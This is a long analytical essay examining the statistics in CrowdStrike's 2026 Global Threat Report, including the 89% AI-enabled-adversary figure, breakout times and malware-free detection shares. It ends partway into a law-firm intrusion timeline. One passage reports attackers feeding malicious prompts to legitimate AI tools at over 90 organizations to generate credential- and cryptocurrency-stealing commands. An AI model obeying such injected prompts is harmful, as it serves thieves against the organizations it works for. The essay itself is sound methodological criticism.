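# CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report and the 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries

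## What CrowdStrike reported and how it gathers its data

CrowdStrike is an American company that sells software for detecting and stopping break-ins on its customers' computers. Each year it publishes a report on the attacks it has observed. The *2026 Global Threat Report* came out on February 24, 2026, covers 2025 and is 58 pages long.

In the press release of the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) put artificial intelligence first. By AI the company mostly means large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text and code from instructions. It made three main claims:

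- Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for attacker groups known to use AI somewhere in their operations, rose 89% over 2024.
- Criminals took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they broke into.
- At more than 90 organizations, attackers fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools to make them generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

The release sums these up in one line: "AI is both the accelerant and the target." In other words, AI helps attackers work faster, and the AI tools a business installs give them one more thing to abuse.

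The 89% figure is the rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. A group that sometimes uses AI may also carry out many attacks without it, so the figure does not measure the rise in AI-assisted attacks, meaning those in which the attacker actually used AI. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026), a trade magazine article, reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled. CrowdStrike had made that mistake easy by writing "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" under its own headline.

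### The course of an intrusion

An ordinary break-in starts with access to one machine or account. The attacker may get it by buying a stolen password, tricking an employee over the phone, or exploiting an unpatched flaw in a device that faces the internet. The attacker then moves to other machines or accounts in the same organization, looking for administrator rights and valuable data. This is called lateral movement, and the time between first access and the first such move is called the breakout time. Criminals then copy files and threaten to publish them, or encrypt them with ransomware and sell the key, while spies usually stay in the network and keep reading.

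In one case from mid-2025, members of a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls SCATTERED SPIDER phoned a company's help desk and got an employee's password reset. They logged in to that person's cloud account and searched the company's shared files for documents describing its network. They then moved to a virtual desktop and used a second account to fetch the password for the software that controls the company's virtual servers. One of those servers was the domain controller, which stores everybody's login details. The attackers shut it down, attached its disk to another virtual machine and copied the password database, all within three hours of the phone call. The group usually deploys ransomware next.

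Some intruders don't move from the first machine to others. CHATTY SPIDER, a group that targets law firms, persuaded an employee at one firm to share control of a workstation and tried to upload files from it within minutes. The group takes only what the first machine can reach, so this kind of intrusion has no breakout time.

Both cases are interactive intrusions, in which a person works directly in the victim's systems instead of relying on automated malware. The second word in CrowdStrike's name for a group gives the group's type or country: SPIDER means criminals, JACKAL political activists, BEAR Russia, PANDA China, KITTEN Iran and CHOLLIMA North Korea. CrowdStrike calls attacks made for money "eCrime" and describes groups that it ties to a government as "China-nexus" or "state-nexus".

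### Who collects the data

CrowdStrike's Counter Adversary Operations division produces the report. Its two teams are Intelligence, which identifies attacker groups and follows their campaigns, and OverWatch, which hunts for intruders in customers' telemetry, the activity records that CrowdStrike's software sends back from the machines it runs on. A separate arm, CrowdStrike Services, does incident response, investigating and cleaning up after break-ins at organizations that call it in. The analysts also read crime forums, follow the sites where ransomware gangs name their victims, and set traps. In one 2025 experiment, they left working credentials in a public code repository to see what thieves would do with them.

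According to CrowdStrike's later *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), released in August, OverWatch analyzes 7 trillion events a day. Automated systems reduce these to 14 million daily leads, which result in about 36,000 customer notifications a year. That is roughly a hundred a day, or one for every 140,000 leads. So an intrusion enters the company's statistics only after heavy filtering, by software and then by people, under rules that CrowdStrike has not published.

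By the end of 2025, CrowdStrike was tracking 281 named adversaries, including 24 it named that year, and another 150 clusters of activity that had not yet met its standard for a name. The company reads the growing total as a sign of "a larger and more complex threat landscape". That may be right, but the total also depends on how much analysis CrowdStrike has completed, because a group gets its name when analysts have gathered enough information about it, which may be long after it became active.

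CrowdStrike used to explain its sources more fully. Its *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) had a methodology page that described four of them: the Intelligence team, OverWatch, the telemetry database, and the incident responders. The 2026 edition has no such page. On the new report's website, CrowdStrike (2026) describes its source only as proprietary threat intelligence gathered in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) did supply a short note on methods for the August report, warning that a statistic may cover all or only part of the period.

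CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attacks it reports. Eight of the report's 58 pages list its products and services, and several case studies name the product that would have caught the intruder. The company's commercial interest has not weakened since. In December, Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, relayed that figure from CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, and told investors that the threat seemed to be helping the company's results. This interest bears on which numbers the company puts in a headline, though it doesn't make them wrong.

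### What the company can and cannot see

CrowdStrike learns of attacks on businesses that don't use its protection only indirectly, for example when a victim calls in CrowdStrike's incident responders or the thieves boast online. North America accounted for 55% of interactive intrusions in 2025. Some of that share must reflect where attackers find money and secrets, and some presumably reflects where CrowdStrike has customers, but the report offers no way to separate the two.

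Even inside a customer's network, some machines lack CrowdStrike's sensor, a small program that records what happens on a computer and sends the data back to the company. CrowdStrike calls a system "unmanaged" if it lacks such a sensor or other security tools, and skilled attackers look for these systems. During the three-hour SCATTERED SPIDER break-in, the group touched only one managed machine. In another incident, which CrowdStrike took from outside reporting, the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER ran its encryption program from an unpatched webcam.

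CrowdStrike's coverage is weakest at the network's edge, on the firewalls, gateways and VPN appliances through which remote staff connect. For more than two years, a Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls HOLLOW PANDA broke into one manufacturer's VPN appliances in several countries, and the analysts still cannot determine how because they lack visibility. Another Chinese group, WARP PANDA, kept its access to one victim from October 2023 until mid-2025. Yearly counts leave out an intrusion like that until someone notices it.

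Attackers' use of AI is even harder to observe, because most of it happens on their own computers. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a script, the sensor records the script running on the victim's computer but not the conversation. Analysts then have to judge from the code who or what wrote it. CrowdStrike's wording reflects this uncertainty. It states without qualification that PUNK SPIDER used scripts generated by Gemini, but says the group "likely" used others from the Chinese model DeepSeek. When AI leaves no recognizable traces, as in a well-translated email, its output can pass for human work.

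CrowdStrike may also find more attacks because it is looking harder. It acknowledges this in one place, where it reports a 37% rise in intrusions by attackers familiar with cloud services and attributes the increase in identified activity partly to the attackers and partly to OverWatch's own hunting in the cloud. The same could be true of its other figures. In the 2020 edition, CrowdStrike put its telemetry at over 3 trillion events a week. Seven trillion a day is about sixteen times as many, if the company still counts events the same way. During 2025 it also extended OverWatch's hunting to data from other vendors' products, and it expanded the analysis in its August report to include automated attacks as well as interactive intrusions. The *Global Threat Report* does not state whether its growth rates account for a growing customer base. A rise in attacks seen by one vendor is decent evidence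 of a real change, but much weaker evidence of how fast attacks are growing worldwide.

### AI among six themes

The press release gives the impression of a report about AI. The report's subtitle is *Year of the Evasive Adversary*, and AI takes up seven pages as the first of six themes. The others get comparable space:

- Ransomware groups that avoid well-guarded machines by moving between cloud accounts, virtual servers and unmanaged devices.
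- Chinese groups that break in through edge devices, sometimes within days of a flaw becoming public.
- Supply chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches many victims by tampering with software or a supplier that they trust. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency this way.
- Zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers exploit before the public knows of them.
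- Intrusions into cloud services, which rose 266% among state-nexus groups.

All six involve evasion. The main evidence for this is a statistic that does not measure AI use. In 2025, 82% of the detections in CrowdStrike's data were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. The 2026 edition does not define "malware-free", but the 2020 edition applied it to attacks whose first step writes no file, or piece of a file, to disk. The standard example is an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and then uses the administration tools already on the machine. Antivirus software that scans files has nothing to scan, so a defender must notice that an apparently legitimate user is behaving strangely.

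The trend is probably real, but its starting point is uncertain. The 2020 edition gives 40% for 2018 and 51% for 2019, and CrowdStrike's press release for that edition also dates the 51% to 2019. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2025) instead gives 40% for 2019 and 51% for 2020, without noting the change, and the 2026 edition keeps the later date.

The next figure in the series, 62% for 2021, originally covered only detections in the fourth quarter of that year. A year after publishing it, CrowdStrike (2023) compared it with 71% for 2022 as though it described all of 2021.

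CrowdStrike (2025) gave a similar figure, 81%, in a post on its 2025 hunting report, but this is the malware-free share of interactive intrusions. It leaves out automated attacks, so it should be higher than the malware-free share of all detections. The share rises in every edition, so the upward trend holds despite these differences in measurement, but the series shouldn't be used to calculate a yearly rate.

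The malware-free percentage is also a share of detections, so it would rise if automatic tools or better habits stopped more malware before it produced a detection, even if attackers stole no more passwords than before.

### Percentages without counts

The press release is sometimes inconsistent with the full report, most clearly on zero-days. In the release, CrowdStrike wrote that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", but in the report it wrote that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure rose by 42% from 2024 to 2025.

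A 42% rise is different from a 42% share. If attackers had used 50 zero-days in 2024, a 42% rise would mean 71 in 2025, which fits the report's mention of "dozens" in use during the year. The sentence in the release gives a proportion of all vulnerabilities. Read literally, it means that attackers exploit more than two in every five flaws before they are publicly disclosed, which would be a disaster for anyone who relies on installing updates promptly. Nothing in the report supports that. In a blog post from the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) correctly gave the figure as a year-over-year increase, so the sentence in the release is almost certainly an editing error rather than a second finding. A journalist working only from the release could not have caught it.

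The report gives few counts of any kind, and a table of them would have prevented the confusion. CrowdStrike gives growth rates for Chinese activity (38%), attacks on logistics companies (85%) and state-nexus cloud intrusions (266%) without the underlying counts. A 266% increase could mean a rise from 3 intrusions to 11 or from 300 to about 1,100, and a security manager would respond very differently to the two.

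CrowdStrike reports the 89% rise without giving a total for either year, though it does give counts for some individual groups. PUNK SPIDER, the year's most active ransomware group, carried out 198 intrusions in the company's telemetry, up 134%, which implies about 85 in 2024. In the previous edition, CrowdStrike reported responding to 304 incidents in 2024 involving FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members take remote jobs under false identities. CrowdStrike now reports that the group's activity doubled, so the 2025 total should be around 600 if the unit stayed the same.

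## Counting attacks: what the 89% figure measures

The *Global Threat Report* gives the 89% figure four times, each time as the increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries." To calculate such a figure, analysts need a list of groups that use AI and the total number of attacks those groups made in 2024 and in 2025. They don't need to know whether the groups used AI in any particular attack.

The headline of CrowdStrike's press release, "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", applies "AI-enabled" to the attacks instead of the adversaries. To count AI-enabled attacks, somebody has to examine every attack, whoever carried it out, and decide whether AI had a part in it. AI-enabled adversaries can also attack without using AI, and more attacks of that kind would raise the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries without raising the number of AI-enabled attacks.

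Palmer put the two versions in consecutive sentences in Infosecurity Magazine, as if the report's wording stated the same fact with a more exact number.

CrowdStrike has also described the figure more loosely. In the body of the press release, it says AI-enabled adversaries increased their "operations" and their "activity" by 89%. This wording identifies the right groups but doesn't specify what was counted, since one operation could be a single break-in or a campaign against fifty companies. By August, CrowdStrike was describing an 89% surge in these groups' activity "as attackers used AI to scale operations", which also presents AI as a cause of the increase.

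### Four groups in a chart

CrowdStrike comes closest to showing its working in a chart titled "AI threats across the kill chain". (The kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from preparation to theft.) The chart compares the "number of incidents" in 2024 and 2025 for four groups, with a note on how each used AI:

| Group | Use of AI | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | Fake identities and coding help for North Korean remote workers | +109% |
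| PUNK SPIDER | AI-written scripts during ransomware attacks | +134% |
| FANCY BEAR | Malware that asks a language model for commands | +16% |
| RENAISSANCE SPIDER | Translation of lures into Ukrainian | +88% |

Elsewhere in the report, CrowdStrike gives the same figure for PUNK SPIDER and writes that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity "doubled", which roughly matches the chart. The other two percentages appear only in the chart.

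The AI chart probably counts all intrusions by the groups it lists, although its title suggests that it counts only incidents involving AI. The ransomware chapter reports 198 PUNK SPIDER intrusions, up 134%. That count covers everything the group did, and the passage doesn't mention AI, yet the AI chart gives the same percentage. If the chart counted only the intrusions in which PUNK SPIDER used AI, the two percentages would match only if the group had used AI in the same share of its intrusions in both years. CrowdStrike writes that the group "increasingly" uses AI-generated scripts, so an AI-only count should have risen faster than the total.

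(No 2024 total fits the 134% exactly: 85 gives a rise of 133% and 84 gives 136%. The percentage may come from a slightly different tally.)

The 16% rise for the Russian group FANCY BEAR is a second piece of evidence. The AI use that the chart lists for the group is LAMEHUG, a malware family it first deployed in mid-2025. The 16% can't measure growth in LAMEHUG incidents, because there were none in 2024 to compare against.

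So all of a group's attacks seem to count once the group is on the list, whether or not it used AI in them. This is an inference, since CrowdStrike doesn't state the rule and could have calculated the overall 89% differently from the chart. But the inference fits the report's wording, and I know of no published detail that conflicts with it.

AI-assisted attacks may have grown by more or less than 89%. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks one year and 189 the next, and uses AI in 10 of them the first year and 12 the second. Its total attacks have risen 89%, but its AI-assisted attacks have risen only 20%. If the group instead carries out 100 attacks in both years, but uses AI in 10 the first year and 60 the second, its AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold, yet it contributes nothing to the rise in a figure like CrowdStrike's.

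This matters more for some groups than for others. AI may well help with most of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's job applications, so the two counts could be close. For FANCY BEAR they probably differ widely, because LAMEHUG appeared in one campaign that CrowdStrike regards as an experiment.

FAMOUS CHOLLIMA may also account for a large part of the 89%. If the unit is the same, a 109% rise would take its 304 incidents in 2024 to about 635 in 2025. Adding PUNK SPIDER brings the totals to roughly 389 attacks in 2024 and 833 in 2025, a rise of 114%. Attacks by the remaining groups must then have grown by less than 89% for the whole list to average 89%. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA would account for nearly three-fifths of the total increase if those attacks grew by 50%, and about a third if they grew by 75%.

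These estimates are rough, but they fit CrowdStrike's later data. The company attributed 55% of all nation-state intrusions in the year to June 2026 to this one group. A good part of the 89% rise may therefore come from North Koreans getting hired as remote programmers. That is a serious problem, but most readers won't picture it when they hear of a surge in AI attacks.

### What CrowdStrike has not published

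Anyone who wanted to check the 89% would need at least four things that the company has kept to itself.

It's unclear which groups the 89% figure covers. In its AI chapter, CrowdStrike names seven that used AI or probably did: the four in the chart, plus FRANTIC TIGER, BLIND SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER. The company tracks 281 groups, and the full list could be much longer. The chapter also describes AI use by attackers without a CrowdStrike name, including a pro-Russian propagandist and an unidentified group that attacked Ukrainian government bodies. It's also unclear whether the figure includes their activity.

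The totals are also missing, so we can't tell whether these groups account for a large or small share of the attacks CrowdStrike sees.

CrowdStrike doesn't formally define "AI-enabled", so it is unclear whether a group must use AI repeatedly to be listed or whether a single translated email is enough. CrowdStrike says only that FRANTIC TIGER and BLIND SPIDER "likely" used AI, so a strict rule would exclude them. BRASH SPIDER and COOKIE SPIDER are even harder to classify, because criminals disguised these groups' malware as AI software to get people to install it. This tactic exploits public interest in AI but doesn't require the attacker to use any.

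Finally, CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it chose which groups to count for 2024. It may have taken the groups it knew to be using AI by the end of 2025 and counted their attacks in both years. Or it may have used a separate list for each year, which could produce a rise even if no group attacked more often. If ten groups each made 100 attacks a year, and analysts knew of five AI users among them in 2024 and nine in 2025, the total for AI-enabled adversaries would rise 80%, from 500 to 900. The chart compares each group with its own past, which suggests that CrowdStrike used one list for both years, but a chart of individual groups would look the same either way.

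### Busy groups are easier to label

Using one list of groups for both years removes that problem, but groups that attack more often are more likely to be on the list. Analysts mostly learn that a group uses AI by finding evidence of it, and more attacks give them more chances to find it.

Suppose each intrusion has a 2% chance of revealing that the attacker used AI. The chance that a group gets through *n* intrusions without revealing its AI use is 0.98 to the power *n*. For a group with 50 intrusions, that is 36%, so analysts have a 64% chance of labeling it AI-enabled. For a group with 200 intrusions, they have a 98% chance. Growing groups are therefore more likely to end up on the list, even if every group uses AI to the same extent.

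A hypothetical example with 200 groups that all use AI shows how this affects a growth rate. Half of them grow from 50 intrusions in 2024 to 200 in 2025, and the other half shrink from 200 to 50, so the total stays at 25,000. Analysts who go by evidence from 2025 label about 98 of the growing groups and 64 of the shrinking ones as AI-enabled. The labelled groups made about 17,700 intrusions in 2024 and 22,800 in 2025. Attacks by AI-enabled adversaries therefore appear to rise by 29%, even though total attacks didn't increase and AI made no difference.

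The size of the bias depends heavily on the 2%, which is a made-up figure. If one intrusion in five revealed AI use, analysts would label almost every group and the bias would disappear. If only one in a thousand did, the measured rise for the same 200 groups would be 106%. The true rate may well be low, since most AI use happens on the attacker's own computer, but nobody outside CrowdStrike can estimate it.

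A real group's attack count rarely quadruples or falls to a quarter in a year, so the bias in CrowdStrike's figure is probably smaller than in the worst of these cases. Analysts also have other sources, such as crime forums and other companies' research, and they study some state groups closely however few intrusions those groups make. FANCY BEAR is on the list even though its attacks grew by only 16%. The bias would also be smaller if CrowdStrike had labelled many groups on evidence from 2024.

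### Did AI make these groups busier?

Just before giving the 89% figure in its AI chapter, CrowdStrike writes that most threat actors that have integrated AI into their operations increased their attack volume compared to 2024. It doesn't quite say that AI caused the increase, but the order of the sentences suggests this, and the August wording is nearly explicit.

Testing this would require knowing how much attacks by groups without AI grew over the same period, which CrowdStrike hasn't published. The closest figure is the 27% rise in interactive intrusions that it reported for the year to June 2025. The periods overlap by only half a year, but 27% is far below 89%, and it presumably includes the AI-enabled groups, so attacks by the other groups must have grown even more slowly. The AI-enabled groups probably did outpace the others, but the labelling bias would produce a gap in the same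 direction, and so would several ordinary explanations.

Successful groups have more money and people to try new tools. Skill may matter even more, since CrowdStrike notes that using AI well typically takes technical proficiency and the expertise to spot errors in the output. If skilled groups both adopt AI sooner and attack more, AI adoption and growth in attacks will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

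The timing of AI adoption also does little to show whether AI caused the increase. CrowdStrike describes PUNK SPIDER's use of AI-generated scripts as the continuation of a 2024 trend. If the group was already using them that year, comparing 2024 with 2025 doesn't show how its attacks changed after it adopted them. The date of FANCY BEAR's new malware is known, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness from it, and the 89% figure still includes the group's additional attacks.

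The claim that AI led to more attacks is most believable for FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. Its workers use AI to create personas, manage several messaging accounts and do the programming they were hired for, which lets one person hold more jobs. A script that PUNK SPIDER runs after breaking in contributes less directly to more break-ins, though it might free up time for the next victim. CrowdStrike could help settle the question by publishing each group's monthly attack counts before and after its first known use of AI, alongside those of similar groups that hadn't adopted it.

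### The MIT paper on AI-driven ransomware

About four months before CrowdStrike's report, another attempt to count attacks by group had ended badly. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, claimed that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The figure came from 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors". The paper credited AI with every attack by the gangs it classified as AI-enabled. CrowdStrike took the same step between its report and its headline.

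The paper's evidence for the labels was thin. For four of the eight gangs, which together account for three-quarters of the 2,272 events, it cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reports that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mention AI. For Akira, the ransomware that PUNK SPIDER uses, the paper cites a web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the attacks it counted were in 2024.

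The percentage also has an odd denominator. The 2,811 "total recorded" events are exactly the sum of the 2024 events for ten gangs in a later table, which Siegel and colleagues present as the top ten AI-associated groups. Eight of those gangs account for the 2,272 events, and Play and Medusa account for the other 340 and 199. So the 80% is the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten gangs, not of all ransomware attacks. Clop, which the paper offers as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware, isn't in the table.

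The same table allows a calculation like CrowdStrike's, for a different list of "AI-enabled" groups and a different year. Attacks by the ten gangs rose 2%, from 2,751 in 2023 to 2,811 in 2024. LockBit's attacks fell by 29% while RansomHub's more than quadrupled, so a growth rate of this kind depends a great deal on which groups are on the list.

Security researchers criticized the paper in October 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, as reported in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT took the paper off its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

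CrowdStrike's figure is better supported than the MIT paper's claims. The company describes what its named groups did with AI, in some cases down to the model or the prompts, and the report's own wording is accurate. The figure measures growth, not AI's share of all attacks. But the main objection to the MIT paper applies just as much to the phrase "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", because it too turns ordinary attacks into AI attacks based on who carried them out.

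### Later figures that don't continue the series

Since February, CrowdStrike and its executives have given several more numbers that look as though they might update the 89%. Each counts something else:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Up 89% | Attacks in 2025 by groups known to use AI |
| August | Up about 4% | All intrusions in the year to June 2026, including automated attacks |
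| August | 2.5 times | Detection leads triggered by AI agents, relative to leads triggered by humans |
| September | About 26 | "Agentic adversaries" tracked over 30 days |
| December | Almost half | Share of one month's tracked attacks that were AI-assisted |

The 4% comes from the *Threat Hunting Report*. Earlier editions counted only interactive intrusions, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) points out, but in August CrowdStrike began to include automated attacks. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) sensibly concludes that a simple chart of growth over several years is no longer appropriate.

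CrowdStrike charts intrusions over twelve quarters, from mid-2023 to mid-2026, on the same page as the change of method, but doesn't state whether it recounted the older quarters. This matters for the 4% growth figure too, which is a fair comparison only if the company recounted the previous year with automated attacks included. If it didn't, growth on the old definition was below 4% and may have been negative.

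CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into high-volume, opportunistic ones. That could be true, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that AI is helping attackers scale up. The 4% doesn't contradict the 89%, because the periods overlap by only six months and the 4% covers all attackers. The 89% covers only attacks by AI-enabled adversaries, so it doesn't measure the growth of cyberattacks in general.

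CrowdStrike describes the figure for detection leads in two ways that may not mean the same thing. In the August report, leads triggered by AI agents are "tracking at 2.5x the rate" of human-triggered ones, which seems to mean there are two and a half times as many. In the press release, CrowdStrike wrote that they "grew at 2.5x the rate", which could be true if, for example, human-triggered leads rose 10% and agent-triggered leads rose 25%. Either way, a lead is only something for a threat hunter to check, and very few result in a warning to a customer. Many of the agent-triggered leads may come from employees' own coding assistants, which run commands all day and can look a lot like an intruder.

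Adam Meyers heads the CrowdStrike division that produces both reports. In September, he told an interviewer at the company's conference that it had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reported the remark and disclosed that CrowdStrike sponsored the outlet's coverage of the event. An agentic adversary is presumably one that lets an AI agent carry out part of an intrusion, a much narrower category than a group that uses AI somewhere in its work. CrowdStrike wrote in February that attackers had evidently not adopted such methods at scale, so the jump suggests rapid adoption, or at least rapid discovery. But the number of groups doesn't establish the number of intrusions, which could be 30 or 3,000.

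Of these numbers, only the one George Kurtz gave on CNBC on December 2 is, on its face, about AI-assisted attacks. As Thoelcke relayed it, Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. There is no earlier share to compare this with, and the 89% figure isn't enough to calculate one. If attacks by everyone else stayed level, an 89% rise would take AI-enabled groups from 20% of all attacks in 2024 to 32% in 2025, or from 40% to 56%.

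The reported share of AI-assisted attacks also depends on how CrowdStrike identified them, which Thoelcke's account of the interview doesn't explain. If analysts looked for traces of AI in each attack, they must have missed some AI-assisted attacks, and the true share could be well over half. The true share could be far lower if they counted every attack by a group labeled AI-enabled, as they seem to have done for the 89% figure.

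## Timing intrusions: the 29-minute average and the 27-second record

CrowdStrike measures the speed of an intrusion by breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to the first move to another machine. It averaged 29 minutes for eCrime in 2025, and the fastest attacker took 27 seconds. These figures don't depend on which groups CrowdStrike has labeled as AI users.

Breakout time is measured from when the attacker gets a foothold, for instance because an employee clicked a malicious link, according to CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019). It includes the time the attacker spends exploring the network, gaining extra rights and stealing passwords. Yadav's *CrowdStrike 2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) called the previous year's figure an "average breach time", but an attacker who has just broken out may not have stolen any other data yet.

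The average excludes intrusions that never get past the first machine, including those that defenders stop there. CrowdStrike based its ranking of attackers in 2018 on intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and knew what kind of group was responsible. The average for 2021 covered eCrime intrusions "where such a metric could be derived", according to IT World Canada (2022). That condition presumably excludes many break-ins through firewalls and other devices without a sensor, because analysts often can't tell when those began.

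### Why defenders care

Before a breakout, defenders can often contain the attack by disconnecting one machine from the network. Afterwards, they have to find every machine and account the attacker reached, and missing one may let the attacker back in.

CrowdStrike turned this into a target called the 1-10-60 rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. A team that took the three steps in sequence would finish in 71 minutes, well within the first average breakout time that CrowdStrike (2018) published, which was 1 hour 58 minutes for 2017. Against an attacker who breaks out in 29 minutes, the same team would have 18 minutes left for containment after investigating.

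Even in 2019 the company warned that the rule might be too slow for Russian state hackers. Their average breakout time in 2018 was 18 minutes and 49 seconds, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* (2019).

### The average since 2017

CrowdStrike charts the eCrime average from 2021 to 2025. It fell every year, by 70% in all. But the company's earlier editions go further back, and they show the average rising before it fell:

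| Year | Average breakout time | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | All |
| 2018 | 4 h 37 min | All |
| 2019 | 9 h | All |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | Apparently all |
| 2021 | 98 min | eCrime |
| 2022 | 84 min | eCrime |
| 2023 | 62 min | eCrime |
| 2024 | 48 min | eCrime |
| 2025 | 29 min | eCrime |

CrowdStrike attributed the rise to nine hours, nearly double the previous average, to a dramatic increase in eCrime attacks. At the time, eCrime attackers took much longer to break out than state groups did, so their larger share of attacks raised the average even though CrowdStrike saw no major change in the state groups' speed.

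Jennifer Ayers, then head of OverWatch, had given a similar explanation for the rise in 2018, as SearchSecurity reported. She called the rise "a good thing" and attributed it to better security software and an influx of slower attackers. Some groups also had separate teams for different parts of an attack, which could cause delays between those parts.

In 2018, criminals took an average of 9 hours 42 minutes to break out, longer than state groups from Russia, North Korea, China or Iran, according to CrowdStrike (2019). If that figure is comparable with the 98 minutes for 2021, the eCrime average fell by 83% in three years, and then by 70% over the next four.

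CrowdStrike's average breakout times may not be fully comparable across years, because the figures from around 2020 are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives an average of 4 hours 28 minutes for that calendar year. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike threat report* (2021) gives only 92 minutes for July 2020 to June 2021. These periods share six months. If each half-year had about the same number of timed intrusions, both averages can be right only if attackers averaged almost six hours or more in the first half of 2020 and then sped up abruptly. That's possible, but it seems at least as likely that CrowdStrike changed which intrusions it counted.

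The overlap also confused the press. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2022) gave 92 minutes as the 2020 figure and so described 98 minutes in 2021 as a slight increase. The 98 minutes was a 63% fall from the figure CrowdStrike had published for calendar 2020.

The series from 2021 onward is more consistent because every figure is for eCrime. CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) explicitly limits the 84-minute figure to eCrime.

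### A 65% increase in speed

The drop from 48 to 29 minutes is a 40% cut in time. In its press release, CrowdStrike called the same drop a "65% increase in speed". That is also correct, because speed is the inverse of time and 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65.

The 65% figure is easier to misread than the 40% one. Someone who takes it to mean that breakouts now take 65% less time would expect an average of 17 minutes rather than 29. Still, 40% is the biggest yearly drop in the series since 2021. The previous three were 14%, 26% and 23%.

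### The 27-second record

In September 2023, the fastest breakout CrowdStrike was reporting had taken seven minutes, according to Adam Meyers in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s evolution in counter-adversary operations* (2023), an interview sponsored by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's next annual report (2024) put the 2023 record at 2 minutes 7 seconds. The record fell to 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025.

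CrowdStrike reports the 27-second record without naming the group, describing the victim or explaining how the attacker got in and reached a second machine. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent made the move. A person with a working administrator password and the second machine's address could do it by hand in that time, and a script could do it faster. CrowdStrike may also have started timing the intrusion late, for example because the attacker first got in through a device the company couldn't see.

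The fastest recorded breakout is a poor guide to the typical attack. The record can only fall, and a company that observes more break-ins is more likely to catch an extreme one. If one breakout in a thousand takes less than 30 seconds, a company that times 500 breakouts has a 39% chance of seeing at least one that fast. If it times 2,000, the chance rises to 86%, even though attackers are no faster.

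Meyers told CyberScoop that it was only a matter of time before the fastest attacks took seconds, or even milliseconds (*CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*, 2026). Only a program could break out in milliseconds, but it wouldn't need AI, since computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades.

### Averages and the intrusions they leave out

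Five hypothetical intrusions with breakouts after 5, 10, 20, 50 and 155 minutes would average 48 minutes, the same as the real average for 2024, but their median would be 20 minutes. A security team that always responds in 40 minutes would respond faster than the average breakout but still be too late for three of the five.

Now suppose the defenders stop the slowest attacker before the 155 minutes are up. That intrusion no longer has a breakout time, so the average covers only the other four and falls to 21 minutes. By CrowdStrike's arithmetic this is a 126% increase in speed, even though no attacker got faster and one fewer succeeded in spreading.

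Nobody outside CrowdStrike can tell how much of the real decline happened this way. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that attackers break out faster in badly protected networks. It expected such differences to diminish over time because the attackers it tracks have many kinds of victims. That would correct for random variation, but not for its customers getting steadily better at catching slow intruders.

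The company has sometimes published more than the average. In the year to June 2021, attackers broke out in under 30 minutes in 36% of the intrusions it timed, according to SearchSecurity. For the following year, CrowdStrike (2022) put the share at 30%. The average fell from 92 to 84 minutes over the same period, so the typical attack supposedly got faster while very fast ones became less common. (The 2022 figures cover only eCrime, and the earlier ones may be broader.)

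The 2022 numbers also show roughly how much breakout times varied. If 30% of breakouts took less than half an hour and the overall average was 84 minutes, the remaining 70% must have averaged between 107 and 120 minutes. A defender who took an hour to respond would have been too late for at least three attackers in ten, even though the average breakout took 24 minutes longer than that.

CrowdStrike reports the 29-minute average without the median, the share of breakouts that were fast, or the number of intrusions it is based on. Any of these would help a security team more than the 27-second record does.

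### Four minutes at a law firm

The report's most detailed example of speed isn't a breakout. It is the law-firm intrusion by CHATTY SPIDER, the group that takes only what it can reach from the first machine. CrowdStrike published a timeline of it:

| Time after access | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | An employee lets the attacker control the workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote help program |
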